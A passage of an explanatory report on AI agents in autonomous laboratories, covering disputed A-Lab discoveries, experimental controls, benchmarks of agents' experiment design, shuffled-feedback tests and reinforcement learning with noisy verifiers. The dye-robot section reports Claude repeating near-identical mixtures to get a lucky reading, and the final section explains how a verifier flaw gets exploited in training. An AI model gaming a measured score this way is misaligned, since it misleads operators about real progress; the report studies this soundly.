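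A machine-learning model then identified the compounds likely to be in each powder. A second program estimated how much of the powder each compound made up, using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise, it could try another recipe.

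In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 claimed successes, including two made after the main run, and concluded that the original work had discovered no new materials. They objected that the automated refinement was unreliable and that some fits were too poor to support the identifications.

Leeman and colleagues' other main objection concerned disorder. Many of the predicted structures put two metals in separate, fixed positions. In real crystals, similar metals often share the same positions at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists already know. The group judged that this was probably true of two thirds of the claimed successes.

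The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have nearly the same main diffraction peaks, and the only evidence of order may be a few weak extra peaks. A program that considers only the ordered version can therefore report a good match for a powder that doesn't contain it. The robot scientist Adam made a similar mistake with glutaminase, when the right explanation was missing from its list of possibilities. At the A-Lab, a false success also ended the search for that target, so later experiments were unlikely to correct it.

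Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, acknowledged that a person could do a better refinement than the software, but he defended the results and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His defence answers only part of the criticism. The robots did prepare and test many powders without constant human help, but the claim that the compounds were new depended on the analysis that Leeman and colleagues disputed.

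The team could have run known disordered compounds through the software as a control, to see whether it reported them as new ordered ones. Electron diffraction can also reveal ordering that powder X-rays miss. Scanning the same powders again would not have shown whether the compounds were really ordered.

### Repeating the work elsewhere

Independent replication checks many parts of a procedure at once, including ones nobody suspected. OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one used GPT-5.4 and an automated laboratory to run more than 10,000 reactions and improve a difficult one. Human chemists then reproduced the gains at the bench, according to R&D World's *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners*. If a fault like the dye-coated tips had produced the gains, they would probably not have appeared again at the bench. But if the chemists and the automated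 laboratory used the same contaminated chemical, both could get the same wrong result.

Choosing the right control often requires knowing what else could produce the predicted result. A yeast-research system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden illustrates this difficulty. According to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), researchers gave the system information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system combines language models with automated reasoning and the robot scientist Eve to propose hypotheses, recommend experiments and evaluate the results.

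Suppose an AI system predicts that an acid slows yeast growth by blocking a particular enzyme, and the yeast does grow more slowly. The acid may instead have slowed growth by making the liquid too acidic. Testing a control substance that makes the liquid equally acidic but does not affect the enzyme would distinguish between the two explanations.

The number of failed predictions also matters, because some false hypotheses will pass by chance. Wik's announcement doesn't give that number. At Chalmers, people still set the research priorities, interpret the wider significance of the results and provide ethical oversight.

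### Confounding and random assignment

A hidden cause that affects both a setting and the result can also make the setting appear to have a real effect. A loop can guard against this by changing the setting instead of only observing how it varies, but only if the choice of setting is independent of the other causes of the result.

Suppose the baking robot compares a hot oven with a cool one. The temperature makes no difference, but loaves baked in the afternoon score 6 points higher because the kitchen is warmer. If *p*₁ is the share of hot-oven loaves baked in the afternoon and *p*₀ is the share of cool-oven loaves, then on average

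measured difference = true effect + 6 × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

If the robot bakes all the hot-oven loaves in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, the hot oven will seem 6 points better, even though the robot set the temperature itself. Choosing the oven at random for each loaf makes *p*₁ and *p*₀ equal on average. The remaining imbalance typically adds an error of about 1.3 points with ten loaves of each kind, and about 0.4 with a hundred of each. Random choice also protects against causes that nobody has thought of.

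A different problem arises when a factor almost never changes, because researchers then have little to compare. Google and Molecule.one searched for a new chemical reaction with 384 robot experiments, nearly all of which contained the same two ingredients, and the reaction generally failed. Chemists later found that the two ingredients were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI system had foreseen, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. One experiment without the problem ingredient had worked. After replacing that ingredient and adjusting other conditions, the team succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts.

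Even a properly randomized experiment can miss a direct effect if an indirect effect cancels it. Suppose each extra gram of sugar directly lowers a loaf's score by 1 point, but also makes the loaf rise 2 mm higher, and each millimetre adds half a point. The total effect is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, so an experiment that changes only the sugar will suggest that sugar doesn't matter. To measure the direct effect, the robot has to vary the sugar while holding the rise constant.

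### Where AI agents' experiments go wrong

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can design experiments that tell real effects from artefacts. Each agent received a simulated system with a noisy outcome and a list of variables with meaningless names, so it couldn't rely on prior knowledge. It had to find the variables that directly affected the outcome and estimate the size of each effect. The agent had a fixed budget, and observing the system used less of it than intervening did.

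The test is in some ways easier than work in a real laboratory. The simulator randomly assigns the groups in every experiment, all the important variables are visible, and there are no faulty instruments. The budget was also large enough for a standard statistical procedure, which tests each candidate cause while holding the others fixed, to find exactly the right set in 299 of 300 trials.

Across 3,779 scored runs with 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the errors to agents drawing conclusions before they had adequate evidence. This figure depends partly on the scoring, which counts a mistake as one of interpretation only if the agent had already collected suitable evidence. A separate experiment supports this conclusion more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when given data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, but in only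 9 of 15 when the experiments didn't. With so few cases, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The type of mistake depended on the system. When no variable acted through another, 69% of the errors involved candidates that the agent had never tested, and only 1% came from failing to hold other variables fixed. When there were indirect effects, that failure accounted for 44% of the errors. Agents also chose sample sizes badly, often without working out that a typical comparison needed about seven samples per group for 80% power. The formula for this is nearly the same as for the baking robot's loaves.

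Liu and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Change | Runs with exactly the right causes | Use of controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | Rose from 17% to 78% | In only 15% of runs, even at the largest budget |
| Basic statistical tools | Above 78% with the normal budget | Still rare |
| A limit on samples per purchase | Rose from 21% to 64% | Rose from 22% to 73% of runs |
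| A written five-step procedure | 87%, 73% and 40% for three models | Rose from none to 2.7–4.5 per run |

A controlled experiment varies one candidate and holds the others fixed. With larger budgets, the agents tested more candidates but rarely ran controlled experiments. The share of errors from untested candidates fell from 90% to zero, while the share from uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%, although only 16 errors remained at the largest budget. The statistical tools helped agents get more from cheap observations. Tools for analysing causal structure made no difference, because the agents hadn't collected the evidence needed to use them.

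The purchase limit worked best at seven samples, close to the number the comparisons required, so it effectively set the agent's sample size. Under that limit, the wording of the instructions no longer mattered. The written procedure got three models to run controlled experiments they had never run unprompted, but none of them matched GPT-6 Astra, which found the right causes every time without the procedure. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can supply the behaviour but not the capability. The evidence is mixed, since two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60% and 53%, below two of the three models that had needed the procedure.

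## Testing whether a language model uses the results it is given

A language model can choose good experiments from memory, without learning from their results. To separate memory from learning, researchers rerun the same loop of experiments with the results scrambled, withheld or attached to meaningless names. One test in 2025 found no sign that the results mattered. Later tests with newer models found that the results did help, though the benefit varied widely from task to task.

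### How memory can look like learning

Many of these tests use gene screens, in which a laboratory switches off genes one at a time and checks whether the cells change in a particular way, such as producing less of an immune signal. A gene whose loss causes the change is called a hit. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and the loop has to find as many hits as it can with a limited number of experiments.

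A model that has learned some immunology can list plausible genes for an immune screen before it sees any data. In each later round, it can list the next most plausible genes without using the results. The hits still accumulate, so the log looks like that of a system that is learning.

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses genes this way, with a language model in place of a surrogate model and acquisition rule. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did on average 21% better than Bayesian optimization at finding relevant genes across six datasets. But the language model already knew some biology, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the experimental results it was given. The GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo leaves the same question open.

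Shuffling or withholding the results can help to answer it, and so can two other controls:

| Control | What changes | What a difference in performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled feedback | Real results go to the wrong experiments | The match between experiment and result matters |
| Withheld results | The model sees what it has tried but not what happened | How much the results add |
| Renamed variables | Meaningless labels replace the real names | How much prior knowledge adds |
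| Random experiments | A program picks the experiments and the model interprets them | How much the model's choice of experiments adds |

Shuffled results can mislead a model that relies on them, so the difference in performance between true and shuffled results includes the harm from false results. Comparing performance with true results to performance with results withheld is a better measure of how much the feedback helps.

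### The 2025 shuffling test

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran the shuffling test on BioDiscoveryAgent in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds, and the researchers looked up the outcomes in stored screens of more than 18,000 genes. The table shows the average number of hits over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside the number expected from picking 640 of 18,000 genes at random.

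| Screen | True results | Shuffled results | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

In the IL2 screen, which looks for genes that affect an immune signal called interleukin-2, the agent found about two and a half times as many hits as random picking would. It kept nearly all of that advantage when the results it was given were shuffled. Across the five screens, the agent found 265 hits with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, also did about as well with shuffled results as with true ones.

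Claude's prior knowledge was sometimes more useful than learning from the results. Gupta and colleagues also tested two statistical methods that do use the results, a Gaussian process and a simpler linear model, giving them numerical descriptions of the genes from the small open models. The Gaussian process found 148 hits in the IL2 screen, but in three of the other four screens, Claude with shuffled results found more hits than either method.

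The researchers concluded that such agents show no sensitivity to feedback, which is a little stronger than the data support. If the number of hits varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6, a test with five runs of each kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it is about 11 hits or more. The five screens together make a large, consistent benefit unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

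Shuffling the labels also changes few of them when hits are rare. If 12 of 128 genes are hits, about 106 labels stay correct, because most misses swap places with other misses, but only about one of the 12 real hits keeps its label. An agent that used the results mainly to rule genes out would therefore lose little.

### A newer model that gained from feedback

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They used stored results from Cell Painting, a technique that stains the parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes so that software can measure their size, shape and texture. For each of ten of these features, an agent had to find genes whose loss changed that feature. It could test 1,000 of about 8,000 genes, in ten rounds of 100.

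*Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), by Owkin, the company behind the study, gives the results for each version of the agent, based on ten runs per feature with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the figures below are calculated from the differences it reports.

| Version | Average hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Language model, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Gaussian process, true results | 19.5 |
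| Language model, no results | 20.4 |
| Language model, true hits and misses | 29.3 |
| The same, plus cell measurements for some of the genes | 31.4 |

The best version found 53.4% more hits than the version given no results. It found 13.0 more hits than the version given shuffled results, but 2.0 of those were hits the shuffled version lost because false results misled it, so the feedback accounted for the other 11.0.

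The agents' written reasoning suggests how they used the results. When a gene for one of the proteins in the SWI/SNF complex was a hit, the agent tested genes for the complex's other proteins in the next round. The version given cell measurements noted that losing any of three genes with different functions left cells with a similar texture. It inferred that each loss stopped cells from dividing, then tested other genes that control division.

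The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained only 0.8 hits from feedback, which was not statistically significant. This was partly because 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library of available genes, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The software replaced unavailable genes with random ones. The problem grew as the list of untested genes shrank, so it was worst in the later rounds, when the agent had the most results to learn from.

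Random replacements probably don't explain the whole difference. If they had made up 45% of the choices and nothing else had changed, a gain of 11 hits would have fallen to about 6. Owkin acknowledges that the upgrade changed the model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions together. It is also building a commercial AI scientist, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the shuffled and no-results arms make the finding harder to dismiss.

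### How much the results add

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the biotechnology company Genentech, suggests that both sides were partly right. It tested language models on 20 stored gene screens, again in ten rounds of 100. In the control, the models saw which genes had already been tested but not the outcomes. Each agent's score is the number of hits it found divided by the number expected from random choice.

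| System | With outcomes | Without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |

Every language model in this comparison did worse without outcomes, but most of their performance came from memory. The outcomes accounted for about 9% of Gemini's advantage over random choice and 12% of GLM's. In the Owkin study, the corresponding share was 54%.

Edwards and colleagues also built AssayFormer, a much smaller model trained on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes. Its training rewarded it for finding hits beyond those it would have found without seeing outcomes. It scored 4.83, only slightly above Gemini. Gemini started well and then levelled off, while AssayFormer started lower and kept improving as results came in. A combined system, AssayLoop, uses a language model to choose genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the rest. It scored 5.67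 and found 27.7% of the hits by testing about 5% of the genes.

In one example, after 300 genes had been tested and 24 hits found, the researchers asked AssayFormer to choose the next 100 genes twice, once with the earlier results and once without. The batch it chose with the results contained 11 hits, and the batch it chose without them contained 7.

An operator could run the same check on a live loop by branching it for one round, which takes far fewer experiments than running two full campaigns. But one round provides too little data to settle the question. If the two batches share no genes, the difference of 4 hits has a standard error of about 4 hits. Detecting a difference between hit rates of 7% and 11% with 80% power takes about 800 genes in each arm, or eight such rounds.

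The 20 test screens date from after 2021, so they were not in AssayFormer's training data, but the language models may well have learned from papers about them. That would raise the models' scores when they are not shown outcomes and leave less room for feedback to improve those scores.

### What happens when the names are removed

Renaming the variables addresses this problem. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested five models on seven stored datasets, which included chemical reactions, proteins and catalysts. Each agent had ten rounds to find the best combination of settings, and the researchers described the task in three ways:

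- The default version gave the real names of the ingredients, along with properties such as size and charge.
- The alias version kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1".
- The blind version replaced everything with unrelated words, so that a solvent might become a kind of tree.

The default and alias versions often gave similar results, which suggests that the models reasoned from the chemical properties and didn't just look up familiar names. On average, prior knowledge improved results over the blind version by about as much as one extra round of experiments would, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 rounds.

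Prior knowledge sometimes made the models' choices worse. For one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst. In a protein task, GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids when the name TrpB was given, although these did worse on average. Akke and colleagues dropped an eighth dataset from the main comparison because the models appeared to have memorized it.

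The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, one of short proteins and one of molecules for solar cells. But across all seven datasets, no version clearly beat the average of the statistical methods.

### Measuring whether beliefs move too much

Akke and colleagues then looked at how the models' beliefs changed after each round. They used a second language model to estimate, from each model's written reasoning, the probability that model assigned to each setting being part of the best recipe. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose, and the two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

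They compared these beliefs with a rule that any rational agent must obey. The agent's belief after the next result, averaged over the possible results, must equal its belief now. Suppose the baking robot gives long kneading a 60% chance of being best. If it expected the next loaf to raise that to 70% on average, it would already have reason to believe 70%.

This gives a way to detect overreaction. Define

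movement = the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities

uncertainty = 1 − the sum of the squared probabilities

For a rational agent, the average movement in beliefs equals the average fall in uncertainty. If the next loaf is equally likely to raise the robot's probability from 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%, the movement is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 either way. The uncertainty starts at 0.48 and becomes either 0.32 or 0.48, which averages 0.40, so the average fall is also 0.08.

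If a good loaf raises the robot's belief from 50% to 90% and a bad one returns it to 50%, the total movement is 0.64, but the uncertainty is the same as at the start. If this happens regularly, the robot is overreacting, because each new result moves its beliefs further than the evidence justifies. Overreaction also makes the next change predictable, since high probabilities tend to fall and low ones to rise. A graph of each change against the belief before it therefore slopes downwards. An agent that clings to its old beliefs shows too little movement and an upward slope.

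### Correcting the test for its own noise

The judge's readings are noisy, and noise looks just like overreaction. If an agent's belief stays at 60% but the judge reads it as 65% and then 55%, the belief seems to have moved and fallen back. Each apparent change contains the noise from two readings, so noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the movement at every step. It also gives a perfectly rational agent a slope of

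−σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²)

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the readings have noise of 0.05, the false slope is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by relating the change between two readings to an earlier reading. The change from round 5 to round 6 contains the noise from both of those readings but not the noise from round 4, so relating it to the round 4 reading removes the false link. They correct movement by estimating the noise from how strongly consecutive changes reverse each other, then subtracting it.

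They tested both corrections on a simulated agent that updates its beliefs perfectly, with noise added to the readings:

| Measure | Correct value | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement | 0 | +0.024 | −0.001 |

The corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent between rounds. If the judge makes the same error about a model for several rounds, some of the false signal could remain. The movement correction also errs on the side of caution, because it treats real reversals as noise and so may remove some genuine overreaction.

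Even after correction, all five models overreacted on the six datasets where the researchers could measure beliefs. They also overreacted with the blind descriptions, so unfamiliar names didn't make them more careful. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as in later rounds, when the changes were closer to those a rational agent would make.

### Models that mean to explore but stay close to home

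The models explored less than their written reasoning suggested. They mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but how strongly a model expressed that aim had almost no relation to how new its experiments were. The reasoning models stayed closer to already tested recipes than any statistical method did except directed evolution, which changes one setting of the best recipe at a time. Akke and colleagues call this tendency to cluster choices around the data in the prompt "context-stickiness".

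Instructing the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty made no difference. Giving them a statistical tool that estimates uncertainty closed about half the gap in exploration between them and the statistical methods that seek out uncertain recipes. When the researchers also removed the list of past results, so that the models could learn from those results only through the tool, the models explored about as much as Thompson sampling.

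However, more exploration didn't reliably lead to better recipes. Neither adding the tool nor removing the list clearly improved the average score, and staying close to known recipes may help on datasets where local search works well. The results are good evidence about how the models search, but weaker evidence that changing how they search will help a particular loop.

Akke and colleagues suggest that context-stickiness could explain the 2025 shuffling test. Shuffling changes the results but leaves the same list of tested genes in the prompt, so a model that chooses genes similar to those on the list will behave much the same either way. This may be the mechanism, but if the agent's choices are equally good when the results are wrong, the laboratory is still paying for information that the agent doesn't use.

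### Tasks that memory can't solve

A more favourable test used a physical robot. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match a target's absorbance, the amount of light a liquid absorbs, at three wavelengths. Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures in three campaigns and Bayesian optimization chose them in three others, with 48 mixtures in each campaign. Claude could write Python code to analyse the results. Its prompt used *x* and *y* for the inputs and outputs and didn't mention dyes, so it couldn't draw on knowledge of how colours mix.

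| Target | Mixtures needed, Claude | Mixtures needed, Bayesian optimization | Smallest error, Claude | Smallest error, Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 11 | Not reached | 0.010 | 0.029 |

The targets were hidden settings in a problem with no familiar names, so the model could hardly have matched all three without using the measurements. The comparison with Bayesian optimization is less certain because the researchers ran only one campaign for each method on each target. Two of the paper's authors co-founded the company that makes the robot.

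Claude also started with only five mixtures, an equal mixture of all four liquids and then each liquid alone, while Bayesian optimization started with 12 random ones. This difference accounts for seven of the 11 mixtures by which Claude led on each of the first two targets. Claude could also fit curves that level off at high concentrations, which suit this kind of measurement, while the Gaussian processes used a general-purpose kernel.

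Later in the campaigns, Claude concluded that the remaining error was noise and repeated almost identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. For target 3, it ran simulations to find the best way to do this. The strategy made sense because the goal was to minimize the measured error, but it improves the recorded result without improving the mixture. An operator can remove the incentive by scoring the average of several fresh measurements.

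*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) makes recall less useful by changing the laws of nature. Its 22 simulated worlds have unfamiliar forces, and some also have invisible particles or extra dimensions. An agent places particles, observes their paths with 5% noise, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts new paths. To pass, it must predict those paths to within 10% and score at least 90% for its explanation.

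The strongest of 11 models passed about half the worlds but consistently failed those where something was hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't have the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that it fitted the data without revising its understanding of the world.

Another test replaced the agents' chosen experiments with random ones. The open models did about equally well either way, so their choice of experiments added little. This control separates skill at interpreting data from skill at deciding which data to collect. A final score combines the two, though a model might be good at only the first.

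### Whether repeated feedback is worth having

Even a language model that can use results may not need to read them in every round of an experiment. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) tested this on 36 stored datasets of protein variants. A statistical model predicted how well each variant worked. It started with 96 measurements, about one laboratory plate, and received 96 more in each of six rounds. Claude Opus 5 read reports on the statistical model's errors and proposed changes to that model's settings and to the rule for choosing which variants to measure.

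Over the full loop, Claude's changes ranked new variants no better than random changes did. The difference was −0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to +0.018), and typical scores were about 0.6. Asking Claude for advice only in the first round worked about as well as asking it every round. The two versions scored 39.0% and 39.1% on finding the best variants, compared with 35.9% for random changes.

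Claude's advice did help when the researchers chose the variants at random and let Claude change only the prediction model. The ranking score was then 0.043 higher than with no changes. When Claude controlled only the choice of variants, it did no better than the upper confidence bound.

Every version still used the measurements. The statistical model learned from each new plate, and the software rejected any change to the model, including random ones, that failed to improve its predictions on the data so far. The study found no evidence that a language model adds anything by repeatedly reading results that a statistical model already learns from, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit.

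### What could reconcile the findings

The choice of model is part of the explanation. The 2025 test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Owkin study found a large gain with Sonnet 4.6 but not with 4.5 on the same task. A newer model isn't enough by itself, though. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the five models that overreacted and explored too little, and Claude Opus 5 did well with the dyes but showed no detectable gain from repeated feedback on the proteins.

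The tasks also differ in how much a model can do from memory, and so in how much is left to learn from results. In the Genentech study, Gemini found over four times as many hits as random choice without seeing any outcomes. In the Owkin study, the figure was less than twice as many, perhaps because the literature says less about which genes change the texture of a cell. Results also help more when one hit helps predict others, as with the members of a protein complex. The Owkin agent also had more results to learn from, with 900 by its last round compared with 512 for the agent in the 2025 test.

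Noise is the difference that the existing studies cover least. All of them except the dye experiment and the simulated worlds replay stored data. Overreacting to a result does less harm in those replays, because a hit in the stored table counts as a hit in the final score. In a real laboratory, it would have a similar effect to setting the noise too low in a surrogate model, which kept the baking robot searching around one loaf that had scored well by chance.

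In the Owkin task, about 3% of the genes the agent tested were hits. Suppose a live test detected 80% of real hits but also gave a positive result for 5% of the other genes. Only about a third of the apparent hits would be real, and an agent that tested the whole complex after every apparent hit would waste most of those tests. Owkin calls it an open question whether the benefit would hold in real experiments.

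Before buying any reagents, an operator can partly test whether the model uses its results. The Owkin campaigns cost about $1.50 each in model fees, so running ten with true results, ten with shuffled results and ten with none would cost about $45. Adding false hits and misses to the stored data, at the rates measured in the laboratory's replicates, would show how much noise the results can contain and still help the agent.

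## Training a model on rewards that are sometimes wrong

A language model loses the results in its prompt when the session ends, but training builds results into its weights, where nobody can simply delete a false one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on maths and programming, the model writes answers, a verifier scores them, and the training software makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier may be a program that runs tests, a rule that compares the final answer with an answer key, or another language model. All of these make mistakes. The harm depends on how many mistakes they make and on whether the same mistake recurs.

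### How group-relative training works

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

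Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. Correct scoring gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The table shows how different scoring errors affect this group.

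| Verifier's error | Rewards | Advantage of the right answer | Advantages of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Rejects the right answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Flips the whole group | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

Accepting a wrong answer gives it the same advantage as a right one. Rejecting the only right answer in a group makes all the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Flipping every reward in the group trains the model toward the wrong answers and away from the right ones. Adding the same amount to every reward does no harm, because advantages depend only on the differences between rewards.

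### What random errors do on average

Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier rewards a wrong answer, and *b* the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average, and a right answer earns 1 − *b*. If the true reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, a single formula covers both:

expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true reward

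With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right ones 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more, as they do whenever *a* + *b* is below 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the rewards carry no information, and above 1 wrong answers earn more on average.

Cai, Wang and colleagues prove this formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). They assume that the error rates are the same for every question and every answer, and that, among right answers and among wrong ones, the chance of the verifier misjudging an answer does not depend on how the model wrote it. The formula describes rewards before GRPO turns them into advantages. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which can change the average, so two patterns of error with the same *a* and *b* may train a model differently.

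Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the analysis to a whole training run. If *p* is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, then in the simplest case

rate of change of *p* = −*η* × (1 − *a* − *b*)/*σ* × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* depends on the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only 1 − *a* − *b* can be negative, so its sign decides whether the model gets better or worse. While it is positive, the theory predicts that errors slow the training but don't change where it ends up. A value of 0.5 means roughly twice as many training steps. The equation also shows that if every answer is wrong, *p* stays at 1, because there is no right answer to reward.

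To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the verdicts on its answers. They repeated the training five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| False positives | False negatives | 1 − *a* − *b* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
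| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up is still untested, because the runs ended after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were behind.

The two settings with a value of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, likely because most answers were wrong to begin with. If 13 of 100 answers are right, a 70% false-positive rate means rewarding all 13 along with about 61 wrong ones. A 70% false-negative rate means rewarding only about 4 answers, all of them right. Most of the paper's authors work at the company Cognichip AI.

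### Whole-group errors and single-answer errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and rewarded each answer according to the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes flipped every test result for a whole group of 16 answers to a problem, deciding at random each time the problem came up. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems, with no errors in the scoring.

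| Chance of flipping a group | Training runs | Average score late in training | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The observed loss stayed within 1 point at every tested rate up to 20% and was about 2 points at 30%. The intervals include larger losses, though, and cover only the variation between training runs. A different set of 90 problems might give different results.

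This tolerance makes sense for errors of this kind. If a fraction *p* of groups is flipped at random, the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, so at 20% the right answer in the four-answer example still gets an average advantage of 0.6 × 1.73 = 1.04. Each problem also came up about 33 times in training. The chance that most of those 33 scorings were flipped is less than one in 10,000 at a 20% error rate and still under 1% at 30%, but about 12% at 40%, which fits the sharp drop in the table.

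Some of the improvement may not come from better programming skill. Answers without a properly marked block of code always lost a quarter of a point, because the random flips did not affect this penalty. Before training, the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer. Even training with very noisy rewards could therefore teach it to finish and format its code.

Errors on single answers appeared to do more harm than errors on whole groups. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.864 when the software flipped answers one by one and at 0.891 when it flipped whole groups. A second model, GLM4 9B, peaked at 0.866 and 0.900, respectively. The two figures for single-answer errors come from only one or two runs each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

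The gap may come from groups where every answer is right, which become more common as the model improves. Flipping such a group leaves all the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. But with 16 right answers and a 10% error rate on each, at least one is wrongly rejected 81% of the time, and training then pushes the model away from correct code. Average advantages don't explain the gap, because in the four-answer example, misjudging each answer independently 20% of the time gives the right answer an average advantage of 0.99, almost the same as flipping the whole group.

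Plesner and colleagues also ran a small check on graduate-level science questions. The model scored 0.540 before training. Its best score was 0.600 with clean training and 0.603 with 30% whole-group errors. They ran each setting only once. All three authors work at a company, Handshake AI.

### When the same mistake keeps paying off

Randomly flipped rewards resemble measurement noise, because the errors partly cancel over many scorings. Consistent errors are closer to bias. If a verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common.

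Suppose a verifier accepts any answer that opens with a particular phrase. On a hard question, the model finds the right answer once in 1,000 tries and happens to use the phrase once in 100. A group of 16 answers will include a right one 1.6% of the time and one with the phrase 15% of the time, so the phrase is rewarded in about nine times as many groups. An audit before training would find that the verifier was almost always correct, but as training makes the phrase more common, the false-positive rate on that question climbs from 1% towards 100%.

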